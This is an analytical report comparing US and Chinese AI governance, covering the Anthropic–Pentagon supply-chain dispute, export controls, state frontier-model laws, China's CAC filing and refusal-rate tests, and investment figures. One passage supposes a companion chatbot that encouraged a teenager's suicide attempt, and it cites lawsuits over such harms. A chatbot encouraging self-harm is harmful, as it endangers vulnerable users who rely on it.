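In January 2025 Biden ordered the defence and energy departments to lease federal sites to companies building AI data centres, on condition that the companies supplied enough clean power to match the centres' needs. Trump replaced the order in July with one that dropped the clean-power condition and told agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large projects. The Energy Department then chose four of its own sites, including land at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina, and invited developers to bid to build there at their own expense.

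Federal officials have less control over data centres than the orders might suggest. Most data centres stand on private land, and local utilities and state regulators usually decide when a site gets power. But the federal government can lend money. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft had already agreed to buy the reactor's output.

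### Leverage over a few developers

A few American companies make the most capable models and the chips that run them, so a government order aimed at one company can affect customers across the economy. Two disputes with Anthropic in 2026 tested how far officials could use this power.

Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its account of the dispute from the appeals court's opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude posed a supply-chain risk under a 2018 procurement law, and the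 department soon ordered staff to remove it within 180 days. Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026) notes that officials more often give this label to companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments.

Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Hegseth argued that the company's restrictions could make a model shut down in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had acted under two laws, and the courts disagreed.

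In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations, finding that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). Lin also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it. But in September a court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked that court to reconsider (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026).

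After the two rulings, the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it could not cut Anthropic off from those contractors altogether. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars, many times what its Pentagon contract was worth. As a party to a lawsuit, Anthropic has reason to estimate its losses high, but the designation plausibly did more damage than losing the contract, since customers who sell to the Pentagon might avoid Claude to be safe.

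The second dispute was over export controls, this time on models. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that in June the Commerce Department imposed controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and that the company said it would disable both models for all customers, including those in the United States. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about vulnerabilities, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. About two weeks later, the government gave some American companies access to Mythos, according to Albergotti and Smith (2026) in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*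 that by 1 July the government had agreed to lift the controls.

Officials can also influence a company without issuing an order. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. Trump called for his return on 22 November, and the board reinstated him the next day (Orton 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). In its announcement, Nvidia credited "input from senior levels of the United States government" for the board's confidence that his return posed no security risk. Administration officials had spent the weekend planning and offering the company assurances, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*. The board may well have wanted Huang back anyway, but Nvidia's sales to China depend on licences from the same government, so the company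 had good reason to want official approval.

### Different presidents, different policies

Biden's officials mostly gave grants with conditions and wrote general rules. Shortly before leaving office, they published a "diffusion rule" that would have sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports. Trump's officials withdrew it in May 2025 and have relied more on deals with individual companies, such as the Intel stake and the share of Nvidia's revenue. They also proposed cutting the NSF's 2026 budget by more than half, but Congress refused.

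Both administrations wanted chip factories on American soil and tried to keep Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China. But the government's methods have changed so much since 2022 that anyone who credits "the US model" with a result needs to say which version they mean.

### Industrial policy under other names

Some scholars thought "market-led" was misleading long before the Intel deal. In *Swimming Against the Current* (2008), the sociologist Fred Block argued that the United States has a "hidden developmental state". Japan's planners were concentrated in one ministry, but American officials are spread over many agencies and laboratories, where they look for promising ideas, fund several groups at once and introduce inventors to investors and customers. Block thought this system stayed hidden because it contradicted the free-market beliefs that dominated American politics.

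Block and Matthew Keller tested the idea using a magazine's annual awards for the 100 best new technologies. In the 1970s, most American winners came from companies working on their own. In the two decades before 2006, most came from partnerships between business and government, including federal laboratories and federally funded university research. But an awards list is a rough sample of innovation, and a project that received public money may not have needed it.

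The economist Mariana Mazzucato made a similar case to a wider audience in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013). She traced the main technologies in the iPhone, including the internet, GPS, touch screens and the voice assistant Siri, to public funding, much of it military. She also complained that the public takes the risks without sharing in the profits. The government guaranteed a $535 million loan to the solar company Solyndra, which went bankrupt in 2011, and taxpayers bore most of the loss. Tesla received a $465 million federal loan at about the same time and became very valuable, but taxpayers only got their money back with interest. The Intel stake resembles what Mazzucato recommended because it lets the public share in any gains.

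Critics reply that funding research or buying products is different from setting priorities for a whole economy. In *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020), Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi argue that Mazzucato credits governments with results that officials never planned, and that private companies did most of the work of turning inventions into products people wanted.

DARPA's desert races support the critics' point about intention. Congress wanted a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015, and DARPA held the races to help reach that goal. The military missed the target, but the races led to Google's self-driving project. Because their purpose was military, the races weren't industrial policy, even though they helped an industry grow. The CHIPS Act and the quantum stakes were industrial policy because officials chose those industries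 deliberately.

Block and Mazzucato are right that Washington has done far more than its free-market reputation suggests, and since 2022 it has done much of it openly. But these policies cover only a few industries, and none sets priorities for the economy as a whole.

### Priorities, capital, losses and refusals

The two systems differ most clearly in who chooses the priorities. Chinese ministries publish lists of favoured technologies, while American companies chose to build large language models, and ever larger data centres to run them, without a national plan that required it. The US government decides narrower questions, such as which chips China may buy and on what terms the military will use a model.

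CSIS adds that Chinese policy often supports whole sectors and lets companies compete, while the Intel stake suggests that the US prefers to pick winning firms. That was a fair reading of the Intel deal, but nine quantum deals in a week look more like support for a sector.

Private investors supply most of the capital for AI in the United States. Stanford HAI counted about $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, much less than private investors invested in 2025 alone. In China the state supplies a much larger share, including most of the new money in venture funds, although High-Flyer funded DeepSeek with its own money.

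When an American AI company fails, its shareholders and lenders take most of the loss, and taxpayers are exposed mainly through government loans and the new equity stakes. In China, more of the loss falls on state banks, local governments and state-owned enterprises. A Chinese founder can also owe investors money personally after missing a target, while an American founder can usually close a failed start-up and begin another. Large American companies might also be better protected than they appear, since in 2008 Washington rescued banks and carmakers whose owners were supposed to bear the losses.

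An American company can legally refuse the government, but refusing may have consequences. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court papers on how Intel's board came to accept the government's stake. According to Intel's notes, a Commerce Department lawyer warned its finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The lawyer accepted that the board could say no, but said he could not predict the consequences. The directors recorded that the proposed terms were unattractive and approved the deal two days later. A shareholder who is suing calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

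Anthropic refused and suffered for it, but it was able to sue the government and win part of its case. A Chinese developer can turn down a local fund's money, but it would have little hope of overturning a security order in court, because Chinese courts work under the Party's leadership. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Ten days later the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company Ma controlled, and Ant then restructured its business under their supervision.

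## AI law in China and the United States

Neither country has a comprehensive national AI law. China has separate rules for particular kinds of AI service, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has led the work on most of them. In the United States, states have written most of the binding AI rules, and the White House is trying to get rid of some of them.

### China's rules, service by service

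The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began by regulating recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which videos, products and news stories an app shows. Since March 2022 companies have had to let users turn off personalised recommendations, and they may not use the software to charge customers unreasonably different prices. They must also promote "positive energy", the Party's phrase for uplifting content that suits its message. The Carnegie Endowment reports that platforms added the off switch, but provisions like the one on positive energy were too vague to enforce.

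Rules on synthetic media, such as face swaps and cloned voices, followed in January 2023. Providers must label the output, check users' real identities, and tell users to get consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit.

China's rules on generative AI services took effect in August 2023 and cover chatbots and image generators. Providers must use lawful sources of training data, protect what users type, and keep out content that incites subversion or goes against "core socialist values". The rules apply only to services open to the public in China, so a bank that runs a model only for its own staff is exempt. Since September 2025, providers have also had to mark AI-generated content with both a visible label and hidden data in the file.

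The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 applies to all these services. Companies need a legal basis, usually consent, to use personal data, and stricter rules cover sensitive data such as health records. People can refuse a decision made by software alone if it significantly affects them. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's revenue. Government bodies, however, need not tell people about data collection if telling them would interfere with their duties. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, though about 20 states have their own.

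Regulators added two more sets of rules in the spring of 2026. The first, issued on 20 March, requires organisations whose AI work raises ethical risks to set up ethics committees. Some high-risk work, such as systems that affect people's emotions or health, also needs expert review, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. On 10 April the CAC and four other agencies published the second set, which covers AI with a human-like personality, including companion apps. These rules took effect on 15 July. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a legal commentary on the rules, names emotional dependence as one of the growing risks of these services.

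### Permission to launch

Before opening a chatbot to the Chinese public, a developer has to carry out a security assessment, file the model with the CAC, and wait for the regulator to accept the filing. This requirement applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means nearly every public chatbot. The provincial office examines the documents and tests the model, then passes the application to the CAC in Beijing.

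A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks that the developer has to test for, eight of them under core socialist values and the rest under headings such as discrimination, intellectual property and privacy. The developer draws up at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The developer also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95 percent of them. The model should answer another 500 questions, some about China's political system and history, and may refuse no more than 5 percent of them, so a chatbot that avoids politics altogether can't pass.

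The CAC accepted 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The rules were in force for four and a half months of 2023, so the monthly rate rose only from about 14 to about 20. The Carnegie Endowment takes the increase in the annual totals as a sign that officials have become more confident in their ability to control what models generate, but more companies may simply have applied.

### Looser and tighter enforcement

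The Carnegie Endowment describes a cycle between control and growth in China that has run through four periods since 2017. Officials tightened control when the economy and Chinese technology looked strong and loosened it when they looked weak.

A crackdown followed the permissive years up to early 2020 and lasted until late 2022. The economy grew 8.4 percent in 2021, and Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, so officials thought they had room to be strict. They fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. Days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, they opened a security investigation that ended in a fine of about 8 billion yuan. The CAC wrote the first two sets of AI rules in this period.

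ChatGPT then showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind. Economic growth dropped to 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. Carnegie's best evidence of loosening is the revision of the generative AI rules in 2023. The CAC's April draft required providers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which no developer could have guaranteed. Scholars published objections, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version, issued in July, adopted many of the critics' suggestions. The NDRC, the planning agency, also signed it, listed second after the CAC. Around the same time, the government put off plans for a comprehensive AI law.

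The fourth period began with DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, when Chinese AI looked strong but the economy did not. Carnegie saw signs of tightening, including the labelling rules and reports that some DeepSeek staff had surrendered their passports, but it did not firmly predict which way policy would go. The new 2026 rules suggest regulators have become more assertive, although the NDRC also signed the rules on human-like AI.

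The first period does not fit this theory neatly. Growth was steady at about 6.5 percent, yet officials regulated very little. Carnegie attributes this to their belief that China was still catching up. Confidence in technology may therefore matter more than growth, but four periods are too few to tell. The theory also explains changes in how strict officials were better than it explains the rules themselves. When officials became less strict in 2023, they left the rules on algorithms and synthetic media in place, and they have since added new ones.

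### Washington against the states

The US federal government has mostly tried to reduce AI regulation since January 2025. Trump's December 2025 order targeted state laws and directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force. A Justice Department memo created the task force in January 2026, with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and to set conditions that could cost those states some federal broadband money.

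An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, as Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* explains. The administration needs a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it. Congress has so far refused. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The first court challenge was to a 2024 Colorado law requiring companies to manage the risk that AI would discriminate in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that companies could avoid unequal outcomes only by taking race and sex into account, which would violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It also objected to an exemption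 for AI that companies use to increase diversity, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. In May, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The new law requires companies to tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them, and lets those people request a human review.

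The administration did less well in Minnesota, which banned AI tools that make realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. The Justice Department again supported xAI, but Judge Donovan Frank refused in September to block the law (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*). According to AI Challenge Watch's summary, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm, so the free-speech question remains open. xAI has appealed.

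### The state laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. Only the attorney general can seek its fines, which can reach $1 million per violation.

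New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that the state has opened registration for developers. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

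All three laws require companies to disclose information but not to get the state's approval for a model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers this the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The weakness of this approach is that a company can publish a poor safety plan and still release the model.

Congress could replace these state laws with a national one. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July some of the same members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Its requirements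 would vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Unless the FRONTIER Act passes before then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), Transformer judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but Trump would still have to sign it. The obvious bargain is a national safety standard in exchange for limits on state laws. Democrats may not rush to accept it, since the state laws remain in force if talks fail.

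### One chatbot in two systems

Suppose a large company builds a friendly general-purpose chatbot on its own frontier model and wants to offer it to the public, including teenagers.

In China the company tests the model against the 2024 standard, applies to the provincial office of the CAC and waits, probably for months. The regulator can refuse the application or ask for changes, and the company cannot legally launch without its acceptance. After launch, users register with their real identities, and the company labels the chatbot's output. Users can refuse to let the company use some of their data. Because the chatbot has a human-like personality, the July 2026 rules may apply too. Duball notes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that these rules hold providers liable for violations.

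In the United States the company can launch as soon as it is ready. California requires it to publish its safety plan and a report on the new model, but no state official has to approve either. The federal government can still intervene on national security grounds, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. If the chatbot counts as a companion under another California law, SB 243, the company must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, it must also remind users it knows to be minors to take a break.

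Now suppose a 16-year-old who has talked to the chatbot every night for months is badly hurt in a suicide attempt, and the records show that the chatbot encouraged him.

A Chinese provider that discovers illegal output has to stop it, correct the model and report to the regulator, which can suspend the service. The December 2025 draft of the rules on human-like AI would also have required an employee to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian once a user spoke of suicide. A user's family could also sue, but they would probably have to prove that the company was at fault. In a ruling reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a claim from a user whose chatbot had given him wrong information about a university and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The court found that the promise did not bind the company and that the company had taken reasonable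 care. Claims over misused personal data are easier because the data-protection law makes the company prove that it was not at fault.

Frontier AI laws in the United States would do little for this family. SB 53 covers catastrophes, defined as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The company would have to report to California if someone stole its model and people were hurt as a result, but one teenager's injury after months of conversation would not normally count. New York's shorter deadline would not help either, because its law covers the same kind of disaster.

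The family would have better prospects in court. They could sue for negligence or for selling a defective product, and SB 243 lets people harmed by a violation sue. In 2024 a Florida mother sued the companion company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, including one that the app was a defective product, and the two sides agreed to settle in January 2026. State attorneys general can sue as well. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that eight of them sued OpenAI that month over alleged harms to users.

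*China's AI Policies* says that China generally sets rules in advance, while the United States relies on lawsuits after harm. That is mostly right for this chatbot, though California's companion law also sets rules in advance. Chinese regulators have a chance to stop a dangerous product before anyone gets hurt, but the family must rely on officials or a difficult lawsuit. An American family can force a company to hand over internal documents and defend its design in public, but only after the injury and only if they can find a lawyer and wait.

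### Protecting users and protecting the Party

Many of the tests that a Chinese chatbot must pass before launch would do nothing to protect a lonely teenager. Auditors at the Cyberspace Administration of China concentrate on politically sensitive questions, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A model can handle Taiwan and Tiananmen as the Party wants and still give that teenager terrible advice. Loose comparisons count both political controls and user protections as "regulation".

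Some Chinese rules clearly protect users. The option to turn off recommendations, the ban on unfair pricing, the consent rule for faces and voices, and most of the data-protection law would make sense in any country. The duty to promote positive energy and the tests on socialist values protect the Party's control of information. The filing requirement has a similar purpose, since it depends on a service's power to influence opinion rather than how badly it could hurt someone.

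Some Chinese AI rules both protect the public and help the state exert control. Labels help people recognise a fake video, and hidden data in the file can help the authorities trace its source. Real-name registration can keep children out of adult services, but it also lets the state identify who said what. The draft rules on human-like AI put content that endangers national security in the same list of banned material as obscenity, gambling and violence, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026).

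American officials also care about the politics of AI output. A July 2025 order required federal agencies to buy only language models free of "ideological dogmas", and the Justice Department called Colorado's discrimination law an attempt to impose "woke DEI ideology". But the order applies only to models the government buys, and no American regulator tests a public chatbot's political answers before launch.

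Both kinds of rule impose compliance costs on Chinese developers, so both matter to the argument over whether regulation slows a country down. Only the protective rules bear on users' safety, and the gap between the two countries in those rules is much smaller than it looks from a list of Chinese regulations.

### What studies of legal texts can show

Lin Zhu, Wilson Wong, Alfred Wu and Minqiang Zhu compared Chinese and American AI policies in the *Journal of Comparative Policy Analysis* and found that national policies differ while local ones look increasingly alike. They collected 200 official AI policy documents from 2016 to July 2024, read them for goals and methods, and used software to see which terms appeared together. They compared four leading regions (California, Virginia, Beijing and Guangdong) with four less developed ones (Montana, South Dakota, Qinghai and Ningxia). The Lee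 Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026), where Wu works, summarises the study.

California and Guangdong both emphasised talent and partnerships with universities and companies, while Montana and Qinghai had modest, general plans. The researchers conclude that a region's wealth and technical capacity matter more than its political system. This is a useful correction to the idea of two opposite models, but they studied only eight regions, chosen for the contrast between rich and poor, and governments almost everywhere say they want talent and university partnerships. The documents also predate California's SB 53. Guangdong could not pass a comparable law against Beijing's wishes, because local regulations that contradict national ones are invalid under Chinese law.

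A more ambitious approach is to score each country's rules. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) propose 25 criteria in five equally weighted categories: safety, feasibility, scope, user rights and economic benefit. An assessor scores the details under each criterion from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified) and cites the provision behind each score. The researchers have not yet produced full scores for China or the United States, and they say agreement between assessors still needs to be tested.

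The total score could easily mislead. A country that scored 5 for economic benefit and 1 for user rights would get the same total as one that scored 3 for both, if their other scores matched. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the category scores. Assessors leave out state laws unless they choose to include them, so a default American score would omit SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, the main AI-specific rules on frontier developers. A precise rule with a clear penalty also earns credit for clarity and enforceability, so China could gain points for its censorship rules, some of which are very precise.

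*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025) coded policy texts from 2017 to 2024 and found that binding legislation made up 37.9 percent of the mentions of regulatory approaches in China's documents. This is some evidence of the government's preferences, but a document can mention binding laws many times even if no one enforces those laws.

Enforcement records provide only limited evidence of compliance. In the spring of 2025, the CAC announced that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 items of content. Nobody outside the agency knows how many other products broke the rules, so these totals can't be used to calculate a compliance rate. The New York and Illinois frontier laws have no enforcement record yet.

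Even full compliance would not prove that a law had changed anything. Several large American developers published safety plans before SB 53 required them, and they would probably have continued without it. Colorado's 2024 law, by contrast, was binding on paper for two years, and a study of texts would have recorded it as one of the strictest AI laws in the United States, but the state postponed it and then replaced it before it took effect.

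## National totals of investment and capability

Many claims that China gets more for its money are based on two numbers from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. American AI companies attracted 23 times as much private investment as Chinese ones in 2025, and in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) combined the two, saying that China had nearly caught up while "spending 23 times less". Taken at face value, the numbers would mean that Americans spend 23 times as much for a slightly better model.

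But the two numbers mostly cover different companies. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, made the Chinese model in the March comparison and can pay for its AI work out of its own revenue, which does not count as private investment. Anthropic, which made the American model, depends on outside investors. By November, Google, which funds itself, had the top American model, and Moonshot, a start-up with outside investors, had the top Chinese one. In both months, the investment figures left out the spending behind one of the two models.

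### What counts as private investment

AI companies in the United States received $285.9 billion in private investment in 2025 and those in China received $12.4 billion, according to Stanford HAI, which takes its figures from the data company Quid. These totals cover venture capital, private equity and similar deals for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. They exclude takeovers and stock market listings, which a broader measure includes. Neither measure includes spending from a company's own income.

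The ratio of US to Chinese private AI investment depends heavily on the years compared. In 2025, private AI investment grew by 160 percent in the United States and 32 percent in China, which implies 2024 totals of about $110 billion and $9.4 billion, or a ratio of 12 to 1. From 2013 to 2024, the totals were about $471 billion and $119 billion, or 4 to 1. The companies behind the March 2026 models had built up their staff and research over many of those years, so the case for using the 4 to 1 ratio is at least as good as the case for using the 2025 ratio of 23 to 1.

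A few very large deals also affect the 2025 figure. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round was more than three times the total for all Chinese companies. Much of the money went to things other than building leading models. Worldwide, about 42 percent of private AI investment went to the category that includes model developers, infrastructure, research and governance. Companies applying AI to medicine, finance, cybersecurity and other fields received most of the rest.

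Quid also seems to miss some Chinese deals. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese start-ups in embodied intelligence raised roughly 50 billion yuan, or $7 billion, in the first nine months of 2025. Stanford HAI's figure for robotics investment worldwide is $7.8 billion for the full year. That would leave only about $800 million for companies outside China, yet American robot companies also raised large sums, including $600 million for Physical Intelligence alone. The two sources may classify companies differently, or ChinaTalk's figure may include state investment that Quid leaves out. Either way, $12.4 billion looks low as an estimate of what investors put into Chinese AI.

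### Chinese public money

Stanford HAI warns that its figures leave out government-backed funding, and cites an estimate that Chinese guidance funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The estimate comes from *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which combined two databases of Chinese venture deals with company registration records. The paper traced money from 1,863 government funds through as many as four layers of investment and linked more than 90 percent of it to companies that make goods or provide services. The estimated $184 billion went to 9,623 AI companies.

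Their definition of an AI company is broad. They searched the business descriptions in the registration records for keywords, including "big data", "robotics" and "automation", so a firm that installs conveyor belts could qualify. They found about 1.4 million AI companies this way. Stanford HAI counts only 1,766 Chinese AI companies that received funding for the first time between 2013 and 2025. Some of the $184 billion therefore went to companies that Quid would not count as AI companies, and adding it to Quid's total makes China's AI spending look larger than it would under a single definition.

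The best-known figure for guidance funds is much bigger. ChinaTalk reports that they had amassed 7.7 trillion yuan, about $1.07 trillion, by the end of 2024. This is committed capital, which investors have promised but may not have fully paid in. It covers all 2,178 funds in every sector, including some that finance infrastructure through public-private partnerships. Without those, the total is 6.44 trillion yuan.

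Figures for private investment can also include state money. Beraja and colleagues found that 73 percent of the money from government funds went through intermediate funds, many of them under private managers, before reaching a company. When such a manager invests a city's money, a database could easily record the deal as private investment. Part of the $12.4 billion may therefore be public money, and adding guidance funds to the total would count that part twice.

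Chip subsidies further complicate the comparison. China's main chip fund, known as the Big Fund, has raised close to $100 billion in three rounds since 2014, according to ChinaTalk. AI depends on chips, but so do cars and washing machines, so nobody can say exactly how much of the fund's money supports AI. The US CHIPS Act raises the same problem. The simplest solution is to exclude chip subsidies for both countries, though this probably leaves out more Chinese support than American.

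### American public money and company spending

Stanford HAI counted $20.4 billion in federal AI spending from 2013 to 2024, of which $15.9 billion was grants, mostly for research. Spending rose quickly late in the period and reached $5.9 billion in 2024. The count leaves out tax credits, loans and shares in companies, so it would not include the government's stake in Intel.

Large companies' spending on their own data centres matters far more. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), major American technology companies, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. That is almost 50 percent more than all American private AI investment. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that those four companies and Oracle own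 71 percent of the world's AI computing power. A measure of investment that omits these companies therefore leaves out most of that computing power.

Chinese companies also build data centres, but good totals are hard to find. A blog post by the company Introl, *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that Chinese internet firms would invest $70 billion in data centres in 2026. This is a second-hand forecast for a different year, so it can support only a rough calculation.

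### Promises, payments and periods

The $1.07 trillion in Chinese guidance funds is not comparable with American private AI investment in 2025. The Chinese figure counts promises for every industry, built up over two decades, while the American figure counts one year of deals in one industry. The ratio of nearly four to one between them therefore does not show that China outspends the United States.

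Targets can mislead in the same way. Stanford HAI's timeline for 2025 lists China's national venture capital guidance fund at $138 billion, which is roughly what officials hope it will attract. The fund's own capital is about $14 billion, and it covers quantum computing and drug development as well as AI. Adding $138 billion to China's total for 2025 would cut the ratio of US to Chinese investment from 23 to about 2. Similarly, the partners in the American Stargate data centre project said in January 2025 that they planned to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029, but a spending total should include only what they have already spent.

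The $184 billion is closer to real spending, but it is part of a $912 billion total that Beraja and colleagues describe both as the amount the funds invested in the decade to mid-2023 and as the funds' total capital. The difference affects estimates of the yearly rate. If the $184 billion was spread evenly from 2000 to 2023, AI companies received under $8 billion a year. If nearly all of it came in the last ten years, they received about $18 billion a year. The higher figure is more likely because officials set up most of the funds after 2012 and AI investment grew steadily from 2015.

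### Recalculating the ratio

The table below combines these figures. The American totals use federal spending in 2024, the latest year available. The fourth row assumes that Chinese public investment in AI has doubled from its ten-year average, which is a reasonable guess given the new national funds. The last row adds $420 billion for large American companies and $70 billion for Chinese ones.

| What the total includes | United States | China | Ratio |
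|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in 2025 | $286 billion | $12 billion | 23 to 1 |
| Private and public, with the $184 billion spread over 24 years | $292 billion | $20 billion | 15 to 1 |
| Private and public, with the $184 billion spread over 10 years | $292 billion | $31 billion | 9 to 1 |
| Private and public, at twice the 10-year rate | $292 billion | $49 billion | 6 to 1 |
| Private and public at the 10-year rate, plus large companies' data centres | $712 billion | $101 billion | 7 to 1 |

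Once company spending is included, the guess about Chinese public money makes much less difference, and all three guesses give a ratio between 6 and 8. The Chinese data centre figure matters more. If Chinese companies spent only $40 billion in 2025, the ratio in the last row would be 10.

The last row also counts some money twice. For example, an investor gives money to OpenAI, which rents computing power from Microsoft, which uses the rent to help pay for a data centre. The total includes both the investment and the data centre. This happens in both countries, but probably more in the United States, where large start-ups rent a lot of computing power. American companies also build some of their data centres abroad. Microsoft, for example, has pledged $17.5 billion for India. A dollar pays for more staff and construction in China, but not for more advanced American chips, which Chinese companies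 struggle to get at all.

Allowing for these problems, the United States probably spends 5 to 10 times as much on AI as China, which is much less than 23 to 1. But the gap in dollars is wider than the original figures suggest, at about $274 billion in the first row and $611 billion in the last. The dollar gap is more useful than the ratio for judging whether China could afford a particular project, such as an enormous training run.

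### What a 2.7% lead means

The other half of the efficiency claim comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed AI models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into scores much like chess ratings. According to Stanford HAI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led in March 2026 with 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The gap was 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's score.

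In a rating system of this kind, only the difference between two scores has a meaning. If the difference is *d* points, the higher-rated model should win this share of its comparisons with the other:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A difference of 39 points gives 0.556, so, leaving ties aside, people should prefer the American model about 56 times in 100 and the Chinese one about 44. The lead is small but real. For comparison, in May 2023 the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 174 points, enough to win about 73 times in 100.

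The percentage means very little, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Arena could raise or lower every model's score by 1,000 points without changing any prediction about who wins, and people would still prefer the American model 56 times in 100. The gap between the two models would be 1.6% after the increase (2,503 to 2,464) and 8.4% after the decrease (503 to 464).

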